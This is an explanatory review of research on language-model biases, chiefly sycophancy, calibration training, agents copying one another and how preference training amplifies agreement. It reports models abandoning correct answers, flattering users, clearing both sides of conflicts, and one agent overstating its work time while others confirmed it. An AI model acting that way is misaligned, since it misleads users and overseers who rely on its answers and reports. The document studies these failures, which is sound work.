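Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. With *c* as the stated probability, and *Y* as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward for confidence was

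1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 90% gives an average reward of 0.43, while stating 30% gives 0.79.

Hathidara first trained a model on recorded attempts at text-based simulations of household tasks, games and online shopping. The AUROC of the model's confidence rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain is trivial, because the number of steps taken and the length of the output also predict success. On two of the three kinds of task, these two measures alone gave a higher AUROC than the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara controlled for them, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance.

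A further experiment trained the agent while it worked on the household tasks. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent solved as many tasks as before. AUROC in the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward. Most of this improvement came from the agent better recognising which tasks it would fail, and this can help an agent decide what to attempt. To abandon a failing attempt in time, it would also have to distinguish that attempt from a successful one at the same task, and training improved that ability much less.

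## Agreement with the user and with other agents

A model's answers also depend on what other people and agents have told it. Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards the user's view or self-image further than the evidence warrants. It can look like confirmation bias because both produce a one-sided reading of the evidence, but confirmation bias favours the model's own earlier hypothesis, while sycophancy favours the user's belief.

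### One conversation with two explanations

Suppose a shop owner asks a model why her online sales fell in May, and the model blames her new website. She replies that she suspected as much and pastes in the month's figures, which show that sales fell equally in her physical shops. This is evidence against the model's explanation, but the model answers that bad weather probably hurt the shops and that the website is still to blame. It may be sticking to its earlier answer or agreeing with the owner, and the conversation can't show which because both gave the same explanation.

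A researcher can help distinguish confirmation bias from sycophancy by replaying the conversation with the owner saying instead that she suspected a fault in the online payment page, which the shop figures contradict just as much. If the model still blames the website, it is sticking to its own earlier answer, which points to confirmation bias. If it explains away the shop figures in favour of the payment fault, it is siding with the owner, which points to sycophancy. A third version, in which she gives no opinion, shows how firmly the model holds to its answer without encouragement.

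The same model can have both tendencies. In Kumaran and colleagues' latitude experiment, models stuck to their initial answers when they could see them, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted those answers.

### Conformity and ingratiation in people

The classic human comparison is a series of experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had unanimously named a wrong one. People judging alone made almost no errors, but participants in these groups gave the majority's wrong answer about 37% of the time. Roughly a quarter of participants never did. A single actor had very little effect, while three had nearly as much effect as a larger group. Participants also conformed much less when they could write their answers privately.

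Psychologists explain such results by two kinds of influence. Under informational influence, people change their answer because others may know better. Under normative influence, they change it to avoid disapproval, which would explain why people conform less when they answer in private.

A chatbot usually talks to one user at a time, so its agreement may resemble ingratiation, the attempt to make a particular person like you, more than yielding to a majority. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) lists three forms of ingratiation from social psychology: flattering the person, conforming to their opinions and changing how one presents oneself. Most tests of models cover only conforming to opinions. People who ingratiate themselves do so in order to be liked, but these tests record only a model's answers, so they cannot show that it has that purpose.

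### Changing an answer under challenge

In the simplest test, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, challenges the reply without giving a reason, and asks again. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran this test on five chat models in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using the words "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Models gave way even when they had reported high confidence in their answers.

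A changed answer is sometimes a better one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases on mathematical and medical questions. Models changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 43.5% of all cases, and a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7%.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed a test that separates these outcomes and gave it to eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each trial, the model sees a question, its earlier answer and one line from the user, and answers again. They subtract the results of a control without the user's line, because models also change answers unprompted. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems.

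In those problems, which six of the models attempted, a model tracks two counters through a series of steps and judges whether one of them passes a threshold. When the user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones, mostly by recalculating. Without pressure, 15% of its replies showed working, but under four of the six polite challenges the share rose to between 70% and 91%. Most of the replies with working reached the correct answer.

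Haiku 4.5 did the opposite, abandoning correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, it switched to the user's answer 98% of the time. A plain flip rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's abandonment of correct answers as the same behaviour. Nine of the eleven models ran without a thinking mode or with minimal reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that always reason before they answer.

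### Adopting the user's opinion

A user can also state a view before the model has answered. When Sharma and colleagues hesitantly suggested a wrong answer ("but I'm really not sure"), accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. In another test, they asked models to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. Comments on the same text were more positive when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative when users said they disliked it.

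Later studies found higher rates. Batista and Griffiths report that in a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, a plain statement of belief led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, increased the pressure to agree by having the user claim expertise. They took 1,302 multiple-choice questions and added a line to each in which, for example, an experienced physician confidently names a wrong option. GPT-5 chose that option 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B 94%.

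These rates overstate the effect of the expert, because they include questions on which the model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. GPT-4 switched from the correct answer to the expert's on 54% of the questions. On another 17%, it switched from a different wrong answer, and it had presumably already given the expert's answer on the remaining 9% counted in its rate. Still, a single expert lowered its accuracy from 72% to 18%. Asch needed several actors to produce a smaller effect, although his participants could see the right answer.

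Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between a model's tendency to yield to opinions and its tendency to yield to challenges. They used 240 short first-person moral stories and measured how often a line from the user changed the model's verdict on whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The table gives the increase over the control in percentage points.

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite verdict | User mildly questions the verdict |
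|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Models that shifted more under one wording of an opposing opinion also tended to shift more under other wordings (average correlation 0.82), and the same was true of different wordings of a challenge (0.88). However, there was almost no correlation between how much models shifted under an opinion and how much they shifted under a challenge (average −0.01). A single sycophancy score for each model therefore depends heavily on which kind of pressure the researcher chose. Claude Opus 5 did not shift noticeably under either kind, however unsure it was.

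Agreement also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 91.7 percentage points more often on the ten stories where its repeated answers had been most divided, and 17.5 points more often on stories where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed. Giving weight to another opinion makes more sense when the answer is uncertain, but a user with a difficult decision will get far more agreement than the average suggests.

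When Huang and Zhang asked models for a yes-or-no answer, pressure from the user also made "no" more common whichever way they phrased the question, by as much as 26 points for Sonnet 4.6. If a benchmark's only question is whether the action was wrong, part of this shift would wrongly count as a change in moral verdict.

### Accepting a false premise

Sometimes the user's request contains a mistake. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that the models could attribute correctly, credited each one to a different poet and asked for an analysis. The models frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it. This test has a clear standard because the models had already shown that they knew the right answer.

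The standard is less clear for everyday assumptions. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,777 statements from an advice forum, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". They found that eleven models failed to question the assumption in 86% of cases. In one example, a user described his girlfriend as a "psycho". GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviours instead of labels, while a Qwen model accepted that her behaviour might be concerning.

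An unsupported assumption may still be true. The person whose partner seems not to care may have good but unstated reasons for thinking so. The models rarely asked for those reasons, but the 86% figure does not mean that they endorsed a falsehood each time.

### Approving of the user's conduct

Users who ask for personal advice often state no opinion, but they hope to hear that they behaved well. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, gives the example of a visitor who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree. The visitor asked a Reddit forum for a verdict, and the top answer was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home from parks without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

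*ELEPHANT* measures this behaviour using the sociological concept of face, the self-image a person wants others to accept. A model can preserve a user's face by affirming it or by avoiding challenging it. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' replies with human replies to 3,027 requests for advice. A language model labelled each reply, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

| Behaviour | People | Average of eleven models |
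|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or view | 22% | 72% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 21% | 84% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 88% |

The score for each behaviour is the model's rate minus the human rate, so the models' score of 50 points on validation means they validate users 50 percentage points more often than people do. The human replies serve as a comparison, not as correct answers, because people on the internet may be blunter than is useful.

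A model could also approve of conduct that people condemn because its moral standards differ from theirs. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which forum users had sided with the person who posted, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should not clear both sides. In 48% of the conflicts, on average, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. This is the strongest evidence in the study because nobody has to decide which side was right. However, forum users voted only on the original posts, and a rewritten story may present the other person's case so favourably that human readers would side with them as well.

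A separate article by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) compares how often people and language models approve of a person's actions. People approved in 39% of cases, and each of eleven models approved 38 to 55 percentage points more often, according to a chart from the article reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site.

Critics object that such measures count kindness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that *ELEPHANT*'s scores rise when a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, even if it also tells them they are wrong. Replies written to be cold passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user as much validation as the situation called for.

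*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that would avoid this problem. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and doing so makes the reply less sound, for instance by omitting a needed correction. Telling the park visitor that leaving the rubbish was fine meets all three conditions, while telling a grieving user that their sadness is understandable meets at most the first two.

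Companies now publish their own measurements, but these are difficult to compare with the benchmarks. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. An automated audit of about 4,000 conversations per model scored it from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. An average of 1.60 could result from slight flattery in most conversations or from a perfect score in 14 out of 15 and the worst possible score in the other, which users would experience very differently.

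Researchers mostly test models through a programming interface, while the public uses apps with their own instructions and settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the two can produce different levels of social sycophancy, so a benchmark score may not match what people see in the app.

### How much agreement the evidence warrants

A user's opinion is often evidence, like the advice about latitudes, and Bayes' rule again gives the warranted amount of agreement. In an invented example, a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70, and a user who is right 60% of the time says that A is wrong. Such a user would say this with a probability of 0.40 if A were right and 0.60 if it were wrong. The model's probability for A should therefore become

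(0.70 × 0.40) ÷ (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.28 ÷ 0.46 = 0.61

If the model instead drops to 0.30, the excess shift is 0.31. Only a user who was right about 84% of the time would justify a drop that large.

In practice, nobody knows how often a particular user is right. Atwell and colleagues avoid this problem in *BASIL* by attributing the same opinion to different people. The model estimates the probability of an outcome after seeing some evidence, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named third person's prediction, and then with "I believe" in place of that person's name. The change from the first estimate to the second measures the general influence of other people's opinions. They count any further change when the opinion is the user's own as sycophancy. The outcomes include how a negotiation will end and whether an action is moral or culturally acceptable.

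Presenting the opinion as the user's own raised the estimate significantly in all six models with published results. The increase was 1.16 in log odds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which would raise a probability of 50% to 76%, and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which would raise it to 52%.

The third person's opinion, used as a control, accounted for about four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift. A simpler test would have attributed the whole shift to sycophancy. The control may be imperfect, because a user who describes a situation might know more about it than a stranger, and so the user's opinion might deserve some extra weight.

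*BASIL* also tests whether agreement makes the estimates less rational. Atwell and colleagues have the model state the other probabilities in Bayes' rule and calculate what its estimate should have been, without counting anyone's opinion as evidence. Adding the user's opinion significantly increased the average error only in the two Llama models. When a model has already overreacted to the evidence, moving further towards the user increases the error by definition, since an estimate that is already too high gets further from the target if it rises. Atwell and colleagues emphasise this result, but their finding about models that had underreacted is more informative. Agreeing with the user usually brought those models' estimates closer to the right value, even though the user's opinion gave them no good reason to change.

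Training the small Llama model on its own most consistent estimates reduced the user's extra influence from 1.16 to 0.12. However, a third person's influence rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model treated the user more like anyone else partly because other people could now sway it.

### Whether anyone has to notice

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies that measure sycophancy in models and found that none had asked people whether they perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. In ordinary language, sycophancy is insincere flattery intended to win favour, so it involves a motive and a person being flattered. They suggest using a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", until researchers have studied how people perceive the behaviour.

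The objection is weaker for questions of fact, because how an answer feels to the user does not affect whether the model moved further than the evidence warrants, and the definition used here does not involve motives. It is stronger for advice, because the right amount of reassurance depends on the person receiving it.

People may also be poor judges of whether a model is flattering them. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use such a model again. In other experiments, participants considered agreeable models less biased. Human ratings would show what people perceive, but they could not replace tests in which the researcher knows how much the model's answer changed.

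### What an agreeable AI does to a person's beliefs

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic model can mislead even a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and gives a 60% chance to the rule "even numbers going up by two" and 40% to "any even numbers". She tells a chatbot her preferred guess and it offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. If such an example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule (an invented figure), Bayes' rule raises her confidence to

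(0.60 × 10) ÷ (0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 1) = 94%

Her calculation would be correct if the example had been drawn at random from those that fit the true rule. But the chatbot chose it to fit her guess, and would have found one that fit whether or not she was right. The example is therefore no evidence for her guess, and her confidence should have stayed at 60%.

They prove that such conversations leave the average belief of a large group of users unchanged, assuming that users state each guess with a probability equal to their belief in it. Each individual, however, becomes surer of whatever she guessed first. This happens even if the user has no confirmation bias, as long as she doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples.

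To test this, they adapted Wason's rule-discovery task for 557 people recruited online. The true rule was that all three numbers in a triple were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. In Wason's version people chose their own triples, but here GPT-5.1 supplied every triple after the first, so any one-sidedness in the evidence came from the chatbot. All the groups in the table began with 2, 4, 6.

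| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instruction about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

By default, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect on people as it did when told to confirm every guess. People learned least from it and became more confident. They learned most from random triples, perhaps because these ruled out more guesses at once. A triple chosen to contradict "going up by two", such as 2, 8, 14, still fits "going up by equal steps".

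The planned comparisons support the effect on confidence better than the effect on discovery. People shown triples chosen to fit their guess did not make significantly fewer discoveries than people shown triples chosen to contradict it, and those who used the default chatbot did only just significantly worse than those who used the contradicting one. The large gap between the default and the random triples came from an exploratory comparison. The 57-point fall in confidence is less certain because 16% of the people who saw random triples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

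The chatbot's choice of examples probably matters more than a flattering tone. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% of participants found the rule, twice as many as with the default. It is also unclear whether the default choice of examples was sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that GPT-5.1 may have interpreted its task as illustrating the participant's guess.

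The stakes in this game were low, but other experiments have found similar effects on matters people care about. In one set of experiments, participants held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them after short conversations with an agreeable model. In another, participants became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship.

### Copying between agents

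Agents that work together also adopt one another's claims. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko studied AI Village, a project in which several agents have shared a computer environment since April 2025. They found that after an agent saw another's estimate of how long some work had taken, its own next estimate was within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched controls. In one case, an agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

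This is closer to informational influence than to ingratiation, and it can be reasonable. An agent with no record of the time should accept the estimate of one that has read a clock. But a copied estimate looks like an independent check. If three agents each miss the true time by about 15 minutes and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only about 9 minutes (15 ÷ √3). If two of them copy the first, the average is still off by about 15 minutes, even though the three agents appear to agree.

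The harness can prevent agents from copying each other by collecting every agent's estimate before showing it the others. Asch's participants conformed less when they answered privately, but they had already heard the majority, whereas an agent can answer without having received the other estimates. To learn whether agents copy sensibly, researchers could plant a wrong estimate from a peer and vary whether that peer had access to a clock. An agent that weighed the evidence would follow the peer if it had a clock and largely ignore it otherwise.

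## Where the biases come from in training

A finished model's weights combine the effects of every training stage, so its answers do not show which stage produced a bias. To separate these effects, researchers have to change one stage, hold the others fixed and compare the resulting models. Few have done this, partly because pretraining is expensive. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want outside researchers to get copies of commercial models saved after each stage, so that they can measure each stage's contribution.

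### Before and after instruction tuning

Early evidence suggested that instruction tuning caused the biases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families with their tuned versions. They tested belief bias and two choice biases, the decoy effect and the certainty effect. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular.

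In the certainty effect, many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Either preference is consistent with expected utility theory, but switching between them is not, because both chances are multiplied by four and their ratio stays the same.

In all three families, the tuned models showed a stronger certainty effect and stronger belief bias. The decoy effect was less consistent. In T5, tuning strengthened it when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and reversed it when the decoy favoured the more expensive one.

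A model that cannot follow the question and gives the same answer every time scores zero, so a score near zero before tuning does not necessarily mean that the pretrained model judged well. The researchers also took pretrained models' answers from the probabilities of the possible answers, but tuned models' answers from the text they generated. Some of the increase may therefore come from tuned models understanding the task better, or from the change of method.

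### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the role of instruction data more directly in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They chose two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's instruction data is Tulu-2, which consists of conversations. T5's is Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks and has a single answer to each request. Tuning had also changed some of the two models' biases in opposite directions. The table shows the scores from this paper and *Instructed to Bias* before and after tuning.

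| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci to davinci-003) | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5-11B | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

The belief scores compare accuracy on arguments about real things, where the believable answer is also the logical one, with accuracy on arguments about invented things. OLMo's two belief scores may reflect a tendency to answer "invalid" more often when an argument mentions real things, rather than an effect of belief. That tendency would make a model less accurate on the valid arguments about real things and more accurate on the invalid ones, as OLMo was.

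The researchers tuned each pretrained model on each set of instruction data. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models, using Malberg and colleagues' tests for 30 of the biases.

Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much stronger with another, and bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the MMLU exam did. A bias score from a single training run is therefore weak evidence about the training data. Averaged over the three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

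To compare the influence of pretraining and instruction data, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as coordinates and measured the distances between models. Models were closer together when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data did not determine the biases. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same pretrained model and 1.33 between those with different ones. For instruction data, the corresponding distances were 1.24 and 1.28. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, tuned by other developers, showed the same pattern.

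The groups overlap a good deal, however. On a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means tight, distant groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. In a finer comparison using scores for individual scenarios, the instruction data also had a statistically significant effect. These results support the claim that pretraining shapes the biases more than instruction data does, but they give weaker support to the paper's broader claim that pretraining is the main influence.

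It also does not show that the pretraining text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. The main experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights rather than all the model's weights, and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This could have understated the effect of instruction data, although the developers of the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had tuned all the weights.

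The findings of the two studies by Itzhak and colleagues do not conflict, because the earlier study measured how much bias changes after tuning and the later one measured what tuned models with similar biases have in common. Tuning could bring out a tendency that pretraining had left in the weights, which would explain both results. Itzhak and colleagues assume such a "latent bias" in the later study, but nobody has observed it directly, and the pretrained models in the table score close to zero. The later study still weakens the suggestion that human-written instruction data introduces the biases.

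### Copying reported behaviour

If pretraining contributes to these biases, models may have learned biased answers from descriptions of what people do. In four studies, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026, *Mimicry Without Understanding*) tested how GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B respond to such descriptions, with 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Each model read that people preferred, for instance, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. It then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a safe amount in a single currency. When the safe amount was also 10 units, the model followed the reported preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the safe option when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other. When the safe amount was 5 units, the model still did so in 17% of sessions,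 giving up half the value.

In the second study, people were reported as choosing 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do that if the two currencies were worth the same, so the choices gave no reason to think that people liked one more. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In every session, GPT-4o inferred in its written answer that people preferred the chosen currency.

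That inference was more sensible than it looks. The prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently" and gave the choices as specific examples, which a reader could reasonably take as a hint that one currency was more popular. The experiment shows that the models did not check whether the examples supported the hint, but it does not show whether they were copying or reading the prompt in an ordinary way.

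In the third study, prompts described an invented experiment in which people could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7 on coin tosses. Some prompts reported that these people were loss-averse, others that they were unusually willing to gamble. Yechiam and Tarabeih then estimated each model's loss aversion from its own choices, using a coefficient *λ* that is 1 when losses and equal gains count equally and 2 when losses count twice as much. For Qwen, *λ* was 1.74 after reports of loss aversion and about 0.94 after reports of gambling. For GPT-4o, the values were about 1.24 and 1.07. The size of the reported sample, 10,583 people or 43, made almost no difference, although the smaller sample was much weaker evidence of how people generally behave.

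In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion, whose estimates of the average human *λ* were 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and then made their own choices. GPT-4o's *λ* was 1.79 after the review with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Reading the full papers had a similar but smaller effect. Qwen's *λ* varied much less, from 1.17 to 1.05.

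Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for models. But they instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, and an abstract about loss aversion mainly describes how people respond to losses, so a model that copied this behaviour may have been following instructions.

The claim about training also goes beyond the experiments, which put the text in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. A direct test would train one model on data that includes papers on loss aversion and another on the same data without them. The four studies show that a description of biased behaviour can change a model's choices, even when the description calls the behaviour a bias. Bini and colleagues similarly found that a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings made models' answers less rational.

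Copying also does not explain some results. People commonly overweight small probabilities, but the large models in Bini's study did not. The tendency to answer "no" appeared in models but not in people.

### What raters reward

Preference training is the most obvious source of sycophancy, because it rewards responses that people like. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, a data set that Anthropic had used for such training. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

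probability that raters prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *α*₁*φ*₁ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃

Each *φ* is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* measures how much that feature matters with the others held constant. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs that were not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

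Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreement might raise it from 50% to 56% at most. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The study therefore found incentives both to agree and to be right, which conflict only when the user is wrong.

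In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, to check how often the two conflict. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

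| Claims by the user | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Paid workers judged the responses in hh-rlhf, ordinary users vote in Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment draws raters from five countries to capture differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. Their interpretation fits Community Alignment best. In Chatbot Arena, the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, so a model trained on those votes could learn to agree more readily with the invalid claims. The researchers did not test this by training a model on any of the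 three data sets.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the data can still produce a large change in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training that uses a reward model.) In the standard version, developers look for the model that maximises

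average reward − *w* × distance from the starting model

The penalty weight *w* controls how far the model may drift. The distance is the average of log(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the new model's responses. With this penalty, the best possible model gives each response

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward ÷ *w*) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the others, and a smaller *w* makes the shift larger.

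Suppose a user states something false, and the model can either agree or correct the mistake. If every agreeing answer earns the same reward, and so does every correction, *Z* cancels and

new odds of agreeing = starting odds × e^(reward gap ÷ *w*)

In an invented example, the model agrees 20% of the time before training, so the odds of agreement are 0.25. Agreeing answers earn 0.1 more reward, and the penalty weight is 0.05. Training multiplies the odds by e^(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = e², or about 7.39, which raises them to 1.85, so the model agrees about 65% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.5, agreement would rise only to 23%.

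Under the formula that links rewards to raters' choices, the reward gap of 0.1 in this example means that raters prefer the agreeing answer only 52.5% of the time. This preference would be hard to notice in the data, but it could more than triple the rate of agreement. So a small average preference for agreement, such as the one Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, does not rule out a large effect.

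The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap would raise that rate to about 7%. Preference training therefore has little agreement to amplify in a model that already corrects a mistake reliably.

Comparing average rewards is enough to predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. Suppose that every correction earns 0.2, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, earn 1. Corrections have the higher average reward (0.2 against 0.1). With a penalty weight of 1, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19%. With a weight of 0.2, it rises to 59%, because the model produces the charming answers far more often.

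For each question, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that accepted a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. In roughly 30 to 40% of cases, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and fell on the others. These results confirm the predicted direction, though choosing answers by reward is a simpler process than training.

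The results of Shapira and colleagues agree with an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues, who optimised responses against the preference model used for Claude 2 and saw some forms of sycophancy increase and others decrease. The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise agreement with false claims just enough to keep the rate of agreement where it started. In the invented example with a weight of 0.05, this penalty is 0.1. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model this way, and doing so would require a reliable way to detect when a response agrees with a false claim.

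Actual training has produced smaller effects so far. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from another language model, which judged responses by written criteria. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude write the criteria without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

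For each value, researchers trained one copy of the model with criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to express the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for the copies trained towards the opposite. The first group had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the average gap grew steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000.

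The researchers controlled the reward, so this is better causal evidence than a correlation in preference data. But the test was designed to find the effect, using one small model and values chosen for that purpose. Criteria based on 20 randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

Some agreement depends more on the prompt than on further training. In the same study, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else made little difference. Training must have produced this sensitivity to who is asking, but the experiment does not show at which stage. Preference training does not seem to make high rates of sycophancy inevitable, since GPT-5 rarely followed the false expert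 in Celebi and colleagues' test.

### Looking for a bias inside the model

Researchers can also look for the bias in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Huang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B with probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations which of two kinds of prompt the model was just given.

Their first probes were more than 99% accurate because they had learned to detect an instruction to think carefully, which appeared only at the start of the unbiased prompts. The researchers then gave both kinds of prompt similar guidance that differed only in its advice. For instance, in one version the advice was that options listed first may deserve closer consideration, and in the other it was that order is no guide to quality. Average accuracy was still 97.8%.

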